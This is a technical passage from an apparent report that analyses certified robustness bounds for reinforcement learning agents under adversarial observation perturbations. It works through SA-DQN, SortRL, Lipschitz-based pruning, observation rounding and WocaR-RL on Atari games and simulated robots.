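The guarantee for each tested episode survives if its chance events don't depend on the adversary. One can imagine replaying the episode with the same random numbers. The agent takes the same actions, so the game draws the same events and the result is unchanged. For episodes that nobody has tested, the guarantee becomes statistical. If all frames of 50 independent test episodes have certificates, then with 95% confidence at most 5.8% of all episodes contain an uncertified frame. Those episodes lose at most the ceiling and the others lose nothing. At γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the average loss is therefore at most 5.8% of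 200, or about 12. With 1,000 such episodes the limit is 0.6. (Both figures are derived here, and they require that the agent's later episodes start in the same random way as the tested ones.)

### BankHeist: 1.6% of the frames

In BankHeist, where the player drives a getaway car, 98.4% of the frames have a certificate. The averaged form of the straight-line bound allows for the rest by setting τ(s) to 0 at certified frames and 1 at the others. Zhang and colleagues trained the Atari agents with γ = 0.99 and clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so Rmax is 1. The bound on the value loss is

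[2/(1−0.99)²] × 0.016 = 320,

which is 1.6 times the ceiling of 200. In general, the bound is the uncertified share divided by 1−γ, times the ceiling. At γ = 0.99 it is vacuous unless more than 99% of the frames have certificates, and limiting the loss to a tenth of the ceiling takes 99.9%. For RoadRunner it is 52.5 times the ceiling. (These figures are derived here.)

An image classifier with certificates for 98.4% of its test images has a certified error of at most 1.6%, because a mistake on one image doesn't affect the next. In a game, one changed action can alter every later frame, so an agent could lose its whole return even if only 1.6% of its actions lack certificates.

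The published share also counts all frames equally, whereas the bound gives early frames more weight. Suppose 16 of an episode's 1,000 frames are uncertified. The bound is about 15 times the ceiling if they are the first 16 frames, but less than a thousandth of the ceiling if they are the last 16 (derived here).

The attacks hardly change the measured reward, which is 1,235.4 without an attack, 1,232.4 under the ten-step attack and 1,234.6 under a fifty-step attack. The standard deviation between ordinary episodes is 9.8. These results are consistent with the bound, which assumes that every uncertified frame can be attacked and that the first changed action loses everything. Some of these frames are probably uncertified only because the relaxation is loose. Where an action can change, the two best actions may be nearly equally good, and the agent can often correct a wrong button press on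 the next frame. By the performance-difference identity, such a change lowers the return by only the small gap between the two action values.

Trying all the possibilities would settle the matter, but it would take too much computation. BankHeist has 18 actions, so with 16 uncertified frames there could be as many as 18¹⁶ (about 10²⁰) episodes to run. Each would also visit new frames, some of which might be uncertified too.

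### The first uncertified frame

For an agent with a deterministic policy, the position of the first uncertified frame gives a more useful guarantee than the averaged bound. The adversary cannot change the agent's actions before that frame. In Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner the score never falls, so the agent finishes with at least the points it has earned by then, whatever the adversary does afterwards. This guarantee, derived here from the coupling argument for Theorem 5, applies to the ordinary game score without discounting.

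If the uncertified frames are scattered at random and make up 1.6% of the total, the first one comes after about 62 frames on average. In an episode of 1,000 frames with evenly spread points, the policy is then guaranteed about 6% of its score. Real uncertified frames probably come in clusters, because neighbouring screens look alike, so the first one may come much later. The certified share alone does not determine its position, but an evaluator could record it in every test episode with no extra computation.

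### Attacks that find nothing

The Pong agent trained with PGD keeps its perfect score of 21 under the ten-step attack, although none of its frames has a certificate. Either the agent is robust in a way that the relaxation can't prove, or the attack is too weak, and the attacked reward would be 21 in both cases.

Later measurements show that testing against a single attack can be misleading. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) compares several defences under PGD and a second attack, MinBest, both of which try to make the agent's preferred action less likely. RADIAL-DQN, which trains on a loss built from certified bounds, plays Pong perfectly under PGD at ε = 5/255, but its average score falls to 4.9 under MinBest. PGD can also be the stronger attack. On BankHeist at the same ε, one agent in the comparison scores 83 under PGD and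 819 under MinBest.

Zhang and colleagues ran more steps of the same attack, but this shows only that the search has stopped improving. Both attacks also treat each frame separately, so unlike the learned adversary used on the robots, neither plans ahead to trap the agent 50 frames later.

### Is a certified reward impossible?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that for most tasks it is "impossible to obtain a 'certified reward'" comparable to a classifier's certified test error, because the environment's dynamics and rewards are too complex. In their appendix, they list the number of possible episodes and the untested starting conditions as obstacles. They add that with continuous actions, turning a limit on how far the action moves into a limit on the reward requires knowing how the environment responds. They expect this to be feasible only for the simplest systems, such as the inverted pendulum,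 and leave it to future work.

These are good reasons to think that certifying the exact worst-case return is infeasible, but a lower bound is still possible. Theorem 5 gives a weak one, and the score before the first uncertified frame is another. Later methods, including CROP and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), obtain lower bounds by adding random noise to the agent's observations. *CAMP in the Odyssey* certifies expected returns on Freeway, Pong and BankHeist, using 10,000 game rounds for each certification. Li and colleagues certify a lower bound on the exponential utility of the total reward.

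The per-step analysis can also guide the agent while it plays. As Li and colleagues describe it, CARRL (Lütjens and colleagues, 2020) takes the action with the highest worst-case score over all states within ε of the observed one. This gives the agent a cautious choice at a frame where the top action is in doubt. But the guarantee applies to the network's scores, which are estimates of the return, so it does not certify the return itself.

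### SortRL: a limit built into the network

The relaxation is needed because an ordinary network's output can change by an unknown amount when its input changes slightly. Nie and colleagues avoid the relaxation with SortRL, which uses a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than ε.

The design enforces this limit in each unit. A unit adds its own trainable offsets to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The weights are fixed, positive and add up to less than 1, for example 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Adding offsets does not change the difference between two inputs, and none of the other steps can increase the largest difference. Stacking any number of such layers therefore preserves the limit.

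The top action is then certified if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 2ε, because a false screen can lower the top score by at most ε and raise the second by at most ε. If the two best scores are 0.50 and 0.47, the margin is 0.03, so the action is certified for any ε below 0.015, or about 3.8 brightness levels.

Nie and colleagues prove that if the action is safe in this sense in every state, the adversary cannot reduce the policy's value. This is the zero-divergence case of the 2020 theorem. It is also the only case in which their KL version of that theorem gives a useful bound for a deterministic policy, because the KL divergence is infinite whenever the action changes.

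Training such a network directly by reinforcement learning is unstable, because its layers need a normalisation that depends on the typical input, which drifts as the agent learns. SortRL therefore uses an ordinary trained agent as a teacher. Nie and colleagues record 100,000 of the teacher's screens and actions, and train the new network to choose the same actions and widen the margin. The weight on imitation falls during training. The margin term applies only where the network already chooses the teacher's action and the margin is below a set threshold, so it does not reinforce actions that differ from the teacher's.

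At ε = 1/255, the certified shares are 100% on Pong, 99.94% on Freeway, 99.69% on BankHeist and 99.98% on RoadRunner. A second version, SortRL-RADIAL, reaches 99.93% on BankHeist. The normal rewards, 33.9 on Freeway and 1,324 on BankHeist, are close to those of plain DQN. The next table, calculated for this report, applies the two guarantees to these shares. Its last column assumes a 1,000-frame episode in which uncertified frames are scattered at random and points are spread evenly.

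| Agent and game | Uncertified share | Averaged bound, as a multiple of the ceiling | Score guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 52.5% | 52.5 | 0.1% |
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1.6% | 1.6 | 6% |
| SortRL, BankHeist | 0.31% | 0.31 | 31% |
| SortRL-RADIAL, BankHeist | 0.07% | 0.07 | 72% |
| SortRL, Freeway | 0.06% | 0.06 | 75% |
| SortRL, RoadRunner | 0.02% | 0.02 | 91% |

For SortRL the averaged bound is below the ceiling in every game, but it can still be too weak to be useful. On Freeway it limits the loss to 12. If an episode lasts about 2,000 frames, a score of 34 points is 0.017 per frame, or a discounted value of only about 1.7. A bound of 12 on the loss then guarantees nothing, while the argument from the first uncertified frame still guarantees most of the score.

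Zero divergence is possible only if situations that call for different actions also look different. If two screens have certificates for different actions, no screen can lie within ε of both, so some pixel must differ by more than 2ε, which is two brightness levels at ε = 1/255. Atari games probably meet this condition easily, because they draw objects in colours that contrast with the background, so moving an object by one pixel changes some pixels by much more than that. A car that brakes when it is less than 20 metres from an obstacle cannot meet the condition, because its distance varies continuously. If its sensor error can be as large as ε, every position within ε of the 20-metre mark is uncertified, however the network is trained (derived here).

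### Certified shares in 2025

The 2025 comparison also considers why ordinary DQN agents fail so badly under attack. DQN training reduces the average error of the scores, and the paper proves that a small average error can leave almost every state next to one where the agent chooses wrongly. In an example derived here, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses wrongly only in strips 0.0001 wide, one every 0.01. It chooses correctly in 99% of states, but an adversary with ε = 0.01 can always reach a strip. In the paper's example, when even the largest error is small, the only vulnerable states are in a band about 2ε wide around the point where the best action changes, like the band around the car's 20-metre mark.

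The paper argues that such states are rare in complex environments, with a volume of roughly ε^d when the state has d dimensions. This looks too optimistic for smooth problems, because the boundary between regions with different best actions is usually a surface, and the volume of the band around it shrinks only in proportion to ε (derived here). A return certificate depends on how often the agent passes through the band, compared with 1−γ.

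The table gives certified shares at ε = 1/255. CAR-DQN, the paper's own method, trains on the largest errors in each batch. WocaR-DQN is a defence that trains on an estimate of the worst-case return.

| Agent | Source of the figures | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.475 |
| SA-DQN | Nie and colleagues, 2023 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.602 |
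| SA-DQN | 2025 comparison | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.819 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 2025 comparison | 0.898 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| WocaR-DQN | 2025 comparison | 0.979 | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.956 |
| CAR-DQN | 2025 comparison | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.760 |
| SortRL | Nie and colleagues, 2023 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The three measurements of SA-DQN differ enough to change the conclusion. On BankHeist they put the averaged bound at 1.6, 2.4 and 0.9 times the ceiling, so only the third gives a bound below the ceiling. Different trained copies of the agent or different relaxations could explain the differences. The 2025 paper also defines the share over episodes under attack, while the averaged bound needs the frames that the agent visits without an attack.

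The best certified shares in the 2025 comparison, which leaves out SortRL, are no higher than SortRL's on BankHeist and RoadRunner. CAR-DQN instead improves reward under attack. On BankHeist at ε = 5/255 it scores 1,234 under MinBest, compared with 1,051 for SA-DQN, but its certified share at 1/255 is 0.974, compared with 0.991. CAR-DQN therefore has the weaker guarantee, and at γ = 0.99 its averaged bound is 2.6 times the ceiling.

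## Certificates from a network's Lipschitz constant: pruning and quantization

SortRL's certificate depends on the margin between the two highest scores. A policy that outputs a steering angle has no such margin, but a limit on how fast its output changes still bounds the lost return. Ordinary networks also have this kind of limit.

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number such that changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most L times that amount. If the car's policy never changes its mean steering by more than 0.4 degrees per metre of reported position, L is at most 0.4 degrees per metre. L applies to every pair of inputs, so one number replaces a separate certificate for each state.

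### From observation error to lost return

An observation error of at most ε shifts the mean action by at most L·ε. If the policy adds Gaussian noise of spread σ, the divergence τ is then at most about 0.4·L·ε/σ. Multiplying by the corrected constant of the 2020 theorem gives

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ [2·Rmax/(1−γ)²] · L·ε/(σ·√(2π)).

A half-metre error in the car's position gives the same 0.2-degree shift as the earlier steering example, and so the same vacuous bound of 800.

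*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) similarly uses L and ε to bound the cost of safety violations. It describes its bound as tight in the same weak sense as Achiam and colleagues, meaning that the bound is zero when ε or L is zero.

Computing a neural network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024, *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*), so no known method stays fast as networks grow. The usual substitute is an upper bound, the product of the layers' norms. A layer of norm 5 stretches a change in its input by at most a factor of 5, and common activation functions such as ReLU do not stretch it at all, so three such layers give an L of at most 125.

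With ε = 0.075, the size of the attacks on Hopper, and σ = 0.5, the mean action can shift by up to 9.4. The estimate of τ is then 7.5, although a total-variation distance can't exceed 1. At γ = 0.99, the straight-line bound is below the ceiling only if L is below about 0.17. The next table, derived here with Rmax = 1 and a ceiling of 200, varies the norm of the three layers. Its last column gives the KL-based trajectory bound from the discussion of SA-PPO.

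| Norm of each layer | Limit on L | Estimate of τ | Straight-line bound | Curved bound | Trajectory bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 7.5 | 149,600 | 200 | 18,750 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.48 | 9,575 | 198 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.060 | 1,197 | 173 | 150 |
| 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.010 | 199 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.0009 | 19 | 17 | 2.3 |

The trajectory bound is the most useful of the three here. It falls below the ceiling when L is below 1.33, which is eight times the limit for the straight line.

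### How smooth a policy can be

A better estimate of L would help only if the true constant were small, but a policy that responds to its surroundings can't have a very small one. At L = 0.17, changing the observation by one unit, 13 times ε, moves the mean action by at most a third of the noise's standard deviation (derived here), so the policy would act almost the same way in very different situations.

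Barbara and colleagues measured what a limit on L costs. They trained networks with built-in limits to swing up a pendulum, a task whose best policy switches the torque sharply. With a limit of 4 the reward was −157, close to the −153 of an unconstrained network, but a limit of 3 harmed performance. On Pong, the unconstrained network had a constant of at least 738 and scored 20.1. The best design with a limit of 5 scored 17.5. (L depends on the units of the input and the output, so constants from different tasks are not comparable.)

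The method of enforcing the limit also matters. Spectral normalization divides each layer's weights by the layer's norm. On Pong, a network built this way with a certified limit of 5 had a measured constant of only 1.14 and lost almost every point. The product of layer norms overestimated the true constant so much that the method made the network much smoother than the limit required.

Smoother pendulum policies were more robust in practice. Under an attack of size 0.11, the unconstrained policy could not hold the pendulum upright, while the policy with a Lipschitz limit of 4 only wobbled slightly. The value bound does not guarantee this robustness, because a limit of 4 lets the torque shift by 0.44 newton-metres. With noise of 0.5 newton-metres, τ could then be as high as 0.34, which is 34 times the largest useful value (derived here).

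### Deterministic policies

For a policy without noise, τ is 1 as soon as the action moves at all. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, avoid this by assuming that the environment is smooth. A unit change in the action may change the reward by at most L_r and the next-state distribution by at most L_P in total variation. For rewards between 0 and Rmax, they bound the value loss by

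[1/(1−γ)]·[L_r + γ·Rmax·L_P/(1−γ)]·L·ε.

Randomness in the environment now does what the policy's noise did before. If gusts of wind push the car, a slightly different steering angle leads to nearly the same distribution of next positions. Without randomness, a different angle leads to a different position with certainty, so L_P has no finite value. Wu and colleagues test deterministic policies on robots with deterministic physics, so the theorem gives no bound there (derived here).

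The other option is to measure how far the robot strays from its normal path. *CMR* (2026), which studies humanoid robots walking over rough ground, does this for a smooth policy in a smooth environment. Its bound contains L_f^H, where H is the number of steps and L_f is the largest factor by which the physics can multiply a difference in one step. If L_f is 1.1, L_f^H is about 14,000 after 100 steps. The proof omits the effect of the displaced state on the robot's next action, so the growth per step should be L_f·(1+M), where M is the policy's Lipschitz constant (both results are derived here).

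According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoids limited L mainly to stop the robots from oscillating.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and faster. Pedley and colleagues prove that it can only lower a certain Lipschitz bound on the value loss. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

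V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α·c·L̃·ε

in every state, and that L̃ never rises when weights become zero. Here α is the constant printed in 2020, and c converts a shift in the network's output into total variation. For Gaussian policies c is 0.4/σ. For policies that choose from a list of actions they give c = 1/4, which should be √2/4, or about 0.35 (derived here).

L̃ is a product with one factor per layer. Each factor is the smaller of two upper bounds on the layer's spectral norm, which is the most the layer can stretch an input. One bound is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The other is the square root of the product of the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute weights. Zeroing a weight removes a positive term from these sums, so neither bound can rise.

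Pruning can raise a layer's spectral norm. A layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41, and replacing the −1 with 0 raises it to 1.62. So the theorem holds because L̃ is a cruder measure than the quantity it replaces.

### A lower bound on a less robust policy

The abstract's claim that "pruning never makes the policy less robust" does not follow from the theorem. Weights often cancel one another, and pruning can destroy the cancellation. Suppose the car's network passes the position reading to two units, multiplies one copy by 3 and the other by −2.9, and adds the results to get the steering angle. An error of one metre then changes the steering by 0.1 degrees. After pruning the −2.9, the same error changes it by 3 degrees.

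The next table, derived here, compares the two networks for a position error of half a metre and steering noise of 2 degrees.

| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| L̃, degrees per metre | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Limit on τ from L̃ | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| True L, degrees per metre | 0.1 | 3 |
| True τ | 0.010 | 0.29 |

The bound falls by more than a quarter while the policy becomes 29 times more sensitive. Both limits on τ are correct, so the theorem holds throughout.

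Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound "can be loose in practice". Their experiments use networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, whose weight matrices are orthogonal at the start of training and so stretch all inputs equally. For a 256 by 256 matrix that leaves the length of every input unchanged, the spectral norm is 1, the Frobenius norm is 16 and the other estimate is usually about 13. With Hopper's 11 inputs and 3 motors, L̃ at that point is about 75 times the product of the true layer norms, and that product may itself be far above L.

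Pruning also lowers L̃ slowly. If the weights follow a bell curve, the smallest half of them contribute only about 7% of the sum of squares, and removing them from all three layers lowers the product by about a tenth. A factor of 750 separates the network with three layers of norm 5 from a useful bound. (These figures are derived here.)

Their appendix contains a sharper lemma for a single state s, which limits τ(s) to

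c·(‖J(s)‖·ε + ½·β·ε²).

J(s) is the matrix of the network's slopes at s, and β limits how fast these slopes change between states. Averaging over visited states gives a bound that depends on where the policy goes, but it no longer falls with every pruned weight. It also needs a value for β. With the σ of 0.1 that they use, τ stays below 0.01 only if the mean action shifts by less than 0.0025. At ε = 0.075 the β term alone exceeds this once β is above 0.9. They call the estimate exact for ReLU networks, but that holds only while the whole perturbation set stays in a region where the slopes are constant. (Both points are derived here.)

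### What the pruning experiments measured

Pedley and colleagues trained PPO policies with the SA-PPO penalty on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and pruned them gradually after the first quarter of training. They compared four ways of choosing which weights to prune, including choosing at random and removing the smallest, and averaged the results over five training runs. They then tested each policy against random noise and the MAD, robust Sarsa and value-guided attacks.

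The paper's introduction reports up to 25% higher "certified robustness", but this is a test result, measured as the return under these four attacks divided by the return of the unpruned policy. The paper reports no value of L̃ or of the bound. The proof also limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to ε, whereas the attacks may change every number in the observation by ε. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers, so the attacks' perturbations can be √11, or 3.3, times as long, and the bound would have to be multiplied by the same factor (derived here).

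The experiments are more encouraging as a test of pruning. On Hopper, removing 40% to 60% of the weights raised the return by several hundred points under the MAD and robust Sarsa attacks, and by less under the value-guided attack. According to the paper's text, normal performance held up to about 40% pruning on Hopper and 70% on HalfCheetah, while Walker2d's robustness collapsed beyond 50%. However, the appendix lists different best levels for removing the smallest weights: 30% on Hopper, 90% on HalfCheetah and 70% on Walker2d.

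Random pruning had the highest average return under attack on all three robots in the same list, although the paper calls it the least reliable method. This is consistent with how L̃ is calculated, since removing half of the weights at random lowers the product by about 65% instead of a tenth. But the list shows each method only at its best pruning level, chosen after the results were known. In the worst of the five runs, seven of the twelve combinations of robot and method fell below the unpruned baseline.

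Pedley and colleagues also explain why robustness may not rise steadily during training. The theorem applies to a fixed set of weights before and after pruning, but the next training step can make the remaining weights larger.

### Rounding the observations

Changing what the policy sees can also shrink the bound. In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) round each number in the observation to the nearest entry in a short list learned separately for that number. If the list for the car's position contains 0, 0.5 and 1 metres, the policy receives 0.5 for any reading between 0.25 and 0.75. An error that keeps the reading within this range has no effect.

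They derive the matching bound from the 2020 theorem. Let f(s) be the rounded observation. The loss of a policy that always sees rounded observations is at most

ζ · (largest distance between f(s) and f(ŝ)),

over all states s and allowed false observations ŝ. They describe ζ as independent of the policy, but it contains the policy's Lipschitz constant. It contains √L where their own derivation should give L, which makes the printed bound 11 times too small for a network with L = 125 (derived here). The bound also leaves out any return that rounding costs when there is no adversary.

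Rounding can increase the distance in this bound, because a tiny error near a boundary moves the rounded value by a whole gap between entries. With entries 0.5 apart and ε = 0.075, the largest change in one number is 0.5, compared with 0.075 without rounding. If readings are spread evenly, an adversary can push a reading across a boundary 30% of the time, so the largest possible change averages 0.15, twice its value without rounding. For the 17 numbers that describe Walker2d, the chance that none is within ε of a boundary would be about 0.2% (derived here, treating the numbers as independent). Learned lists can do better because their entries move to where readings cluster, which leaves the boundaries where readings are rare.

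Luu and colleagues tested rounding with soft actor-critic (SAC), another training algorithm for continuous actions. Their robustness score is the normalised return averaged over a range of attack sizes, so 100 means no loss. The table averages this score across random noise, an attack equivalent to MAD, and an attack that minimises the estimated action value.

| Robot | SAC | With rounding | With the 2020 penalty | With both |
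|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 55.7 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| Hopper | 46.1 | 56.2 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
| Ant | 44.8 | 53.2 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| Reacher | 96.5 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| InvertedPendulum | 72.5 | 95.3 | 83.6 | 85.8 |

Rounding alone added 11 points on average and took about 5% more training time, compared with almost 50% more for the penalty. Lists of 8 or 16 entries worked well, lists of 32 gave little protection, and very short lists lowered the normal return.

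On the Atari game Freeway, a plain DQN agent scored 0 when the adversary could change each pixel by three brightness levels, and an agent with four learned entries scored 32.9. Evenly spaced entries did almost as well, at 32.7, so most of the gain came from rounding itself.

The attacks may understate what an adversary could do. Two of the three attacks on the robots, and the only one on Atari, follow the network's gradient, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Luu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the defence harder to attack, but it also makes a high score harder to interpret. They did not test a learned adversary, which needs no gradient through the policy. They found a strong correlation between the change in the rounded input and the share of return lost, as the bound would suggest, but did not compute the bound for any trained policy.

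## Penalties that weigh divergence by its cost

A Lipschitz constant limits a policy's response equally everywhere, and the SA-PPO penalty gives the same weight to every state in the batch. But the same change in actions can do much more harm in some states than in others. Suppose a false reading shifts the car's steering by 0.2 degrees both in an empty car park and on a mountain road, so that τ is 0.04 in both places. If the best and worst steering angles differ in value by 0.1 in the car park, the shift lowers the value by at most 0.004. If they differ by 100 on the mountain road, the shift lowers it by up to 4. A uniform penalty makes the policy equally insensitive in both places, although the policy only needs to be insensitive on the mountain road.

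That insensitivity can reduce the normal return. Nie and colleagues warn that a smoothness penalty may limit what the network can express, particularly when the perturbations are strong. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues found that raising the penalty's weight κ to 1.0 on Hopper cut the normal reward to 1,436, compared with 3,705 for the tuned SA-PPO agent. On HalfCheetah even the tuned agent earned only 3,632 without an attack, about half of vanilla PPO's 7,117. On Walker2d, though, the penalty did not reduce the normal reward.

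### The cost of a changed action

The 2017 inequality of Achiam and colleagues shows how to weigh a change in the actions. Zhang and colleagues set its free function of the state to zero, and choosing the unperturbed policy's value function instead gives

V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) ≤ [1/(1−γ)]·Σₛ d(s)·h(s) + [2γ/(1−γ)²]·H·Σₛ d(s)·τ(s).

Here h(s) = Σₐ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)]·Q(s, a) is how much the adversary lowers the expected action value at s, and H is the largest absolute value of h over all states. The visited-state distribution d(s) and the action values Q are those of the unperturbed policy.

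The first sum is the first-order term. It prices each changed action as if the policy then carried on undisturbed. The rest is a remainder, which allows for the perturbed policy reaching other states and suffering more harm there. Since h(s) is at most τ(s) times the action-value range, H also shrinks with τ, so the remainder shrinks with τ². If nothing is known about the action values, the remainder is at most

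4γ·Rmax·τ²/(1−γ)³,

where τ is the worst-state divergence. At γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1 this is about 4 for τ = 0.001, and 396 for τ = 0.01, which is above the ceiling. It is smaller than the straight-line bound only when τ is below about 0.005.

The exact performance-difference identity requires either the states or the action values of the policy under attack. For such small τ, the split avoids this requirement, because its first-order term uses action values only in states that the unperturbed policy visits, and its remainder uses only a per-step certificate.

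The following table applies the split to three of the earlier two-action processes at γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.001, where the straight-line bound is 20. The third is the road with the soft shoulder, where only two mistakes in a row do harm. (The calculations in this part are derived here.)

| Process | First-order term | With the remainder | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake lasts for ever | 20 | 24 | 18.2 |
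| Mistake costs one step | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Two mistakes in a row needed | 0 | 4.0 | 0.02 |

The split is much better than the straight line when mistakes can be repaired and slightly worse when they last. The third loss is purely second-order, so reducing τ tenfold makes it almost 100 times smaller. At τ = 0.01 it is about 1.9.

To first order, divergence at a state s lowers the return by at most d(s)·τ(s) times the action-value range at s, divided by 1−γ. A penalty that reflects this loss would multiply each state's divergence by its action-value range.

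### Averaging the squared divergence

The remainder above still depends on the worst state. Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher-Rao Geometry*, replace the worst case with averages. Their aim is to improve PPO's updates, and they do not discuss adversaries. But their Theorem B.1 holds for any two policies, so it also covers a policy and its perturbed version. The remainder becomes

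[4γ·Rmax/(1−γ)³] × (average of τ(s)² over d + average of τ(s)² over a mixed distribution).

The mixed distribution describes where the car ends up if it follows the original policy for a random time, takes one action drawn from those whose probability the adversary changed, and then follows the perturbed policy for another random time. Each average is at most the square of the worst-state τ, so this remainder is at most 8γ·Rmax·τ²/(1−γ)³. The 2015 training bound takes the same form when Rmax is used to bound the advantages.

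An engineer can estimate the average over d from ordinary test runs, but not the mixed average, which depends on the attack. Lascu and colleagues remove the mixed average by assuming that the mixed distribution gives no state more than C times its weight in d. The remainder then contains only the average over d, multiplied by 1 + C. They call this result tighter than the 2015 bound because it avoids the maximum over states, but its remainder is larger when τ is the same in every state and C is above 1 (derived here). C is always at least 1 because both distributions sum to 1.

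The assumption is a poor fit for an adversary, which tries to lead the policy to states it does not normally visit. In the soft-shoulder process the unperturbed car never leaves the road, so no finite C exists. Suppose false readings cause a mistake with probability 0.001 on the road and always cause one on the shoulder. The first-order term is 0, and the average of τ² over the states the unperturbed car visits is 10⁻⁶, which contributes about 4 to the bound. The actual loss is 18 (derived here). A squared average over visited states therefore cannot bound the loss by itself.

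Even where the assumption holds, the squared average helps only when τ is very small. For the car that is sensitive only in sharp bends, with τ = 0.04 in 2% of its discounted time, the average over d alone contributes 127, while the averaged straight-line bound is 16 (derived here).

### Estimating the worst value directly

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) observe in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that two equally smooth policies can differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. In their example, two routes home earn the same reward without an attack, but one passes next to a bomb, where a tiny change of direction is fatal. A penalty on divergence makes that change smaller but leaves the route next to the bomb. Their method, Worst-case-aware Robust RL (WocaR-RL), also tries to choose the safer route.

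It first uses convex relaxation to find the certified action set of each state, which contains every action the policy might take under some allowed false observation. For a robot, this set is a range of mean actions for each motor. For a game, it contains every action whose highest possible score exceeds the lowest possible score of every other action.

The method then trains a second network, the worst-attack critic, to satisfy

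Q̲(s, a) = expected reward + γ · expected value of [minimum over a′ in the certified set at s′ of Q̲(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state. For a deterministic policy, this is the adversary's own decision problem written in terms of actions. The adversary's choice of observation matters only through the action it causes, so the minimum can run over actions instead of observations. Liang and colleagues prove that repeated application of the equation converges, and that with exact action sets it converges to the policy's true value under the optimal adversary.

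An example, derived here, compares this equation with the 2020 theorem. A car drives round a loop of 100 positions and lacks a certificate at one of them. A wrong action there earns −1 instead of +1 and leaves the car on its route. If the car starts at a random position and γ = 0.99, the averaged straight-line bound is 200, which equals the ceiling. The equation gives a loss of 2 because, unlike the theorem, it accounts for what happens after the mistake.

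This comes close to a return certificate, but two approximations prevent it from being one. Convex relaxation can include actions that no false observation causes. This error is safe because a larger set can only lower the minimum, but it accumulates. If the relaxation mistakenly includes the wrong action everywhere on the loop, the worst value drops from 100 to −100, even though no adversary can affect the policy. For games, the test on score ranges is also looser than SA-DQN's test on score differences.

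The other approximation, a critic network trained on sampled steps, is not safe because nothing limits its error. On Walker2d and Ant, the critic's estimates rose and fell with the measured reward under attack, but on a different scale because training normalises the rewards.

### Weights for important states

WocaR-RL trains the policy to raise both the ordinary value and the estimated worst value. It also keeps the SA-PPO penalty, weighted by w(s) at each state. For DQN, w(s) is the normalised difference between the highest and lowest action values, which is the range in the first-order term. Liang and colleagues justify the weight by what it measures, not by a bound. In Pong, it is large when the ball is near the agent's paddle and small when the choice of action hardly matters.

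PPO has no network for action values, so WocaR-PPO uses a different weight, the ordinary value of s minus the lowest value that the worst-attack critic gives any action there. The two weights can disagree. On the road with the soft shoulder, all actions have the same ordinary value, so the DQN weight is 0. The PPO weight is 0 if the policy cannot be fooled on the shoulder, and 198 at γ = 0.99 if it can (derived here). The PPO weight can therefore reflect a danger that takes two mistakes, but it can also be large in a state where every action is equally good, only because the road ahead is dangerous.

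In ablation tests on four robots, the weights improved reward under attack for both WocaR-PPO and SA-PPO. Removing the whole penalty made WocaR-PPO less robust, but Liang and colleagues attribute most of WocaR-PPO's advantage to training on the worst value.

### Learned adversaries against SA-PPO

The learned adversary of 2021 and a later attack, PA-AD, test how much protection the uniform penalty gives. PA-AD, by Sun and colleagues, trains a network to choose how the policy's actions should change, then searches for a false observation that changes them that way. Learning to choose the change in actions is a smaller problem than learning to choose the observation itself, especially for images. On Atari games, the 2021 adversary had not learned to attack well after the number of training steps that PA-AD needed.

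SA-PPO was much more robust to the 2021 adversary than vanilla PPO. On Ant, the SA-PPO agent kept a reward of 2,511, while the vanilla agent's reward fell to −872. PA-AD then removed much of that advantage. Liang and colleagues found that it cut the SA-PPO agent's reward on Ant to −1,296 and on Walker2d to 1,042, compared with 2,908 on Walker2d under the 2021 adversary and 4,487 without an attack. The exception was HalfCheetah, where the agent kept 2,512 of its 3,632 reward.

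The Atari results are harder to reconcile with the published certificates. At ε = 1/255, Zhang and colleagues reported certificates for all of SA-DQN's actions on Freeway, so no attack of that size should lower its score. But Liang and colleagues report that PA-AD lowered SA-DQN's Freeway score from 30.0 to 20.1 at the same ε. A certificate covers only the network and perturbation set that were checked, so the results may differ because Liang and colleagues' copy of the agent had fewer certified frames, or because the two evaluations processed the screens differently.

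### Training against the adversary

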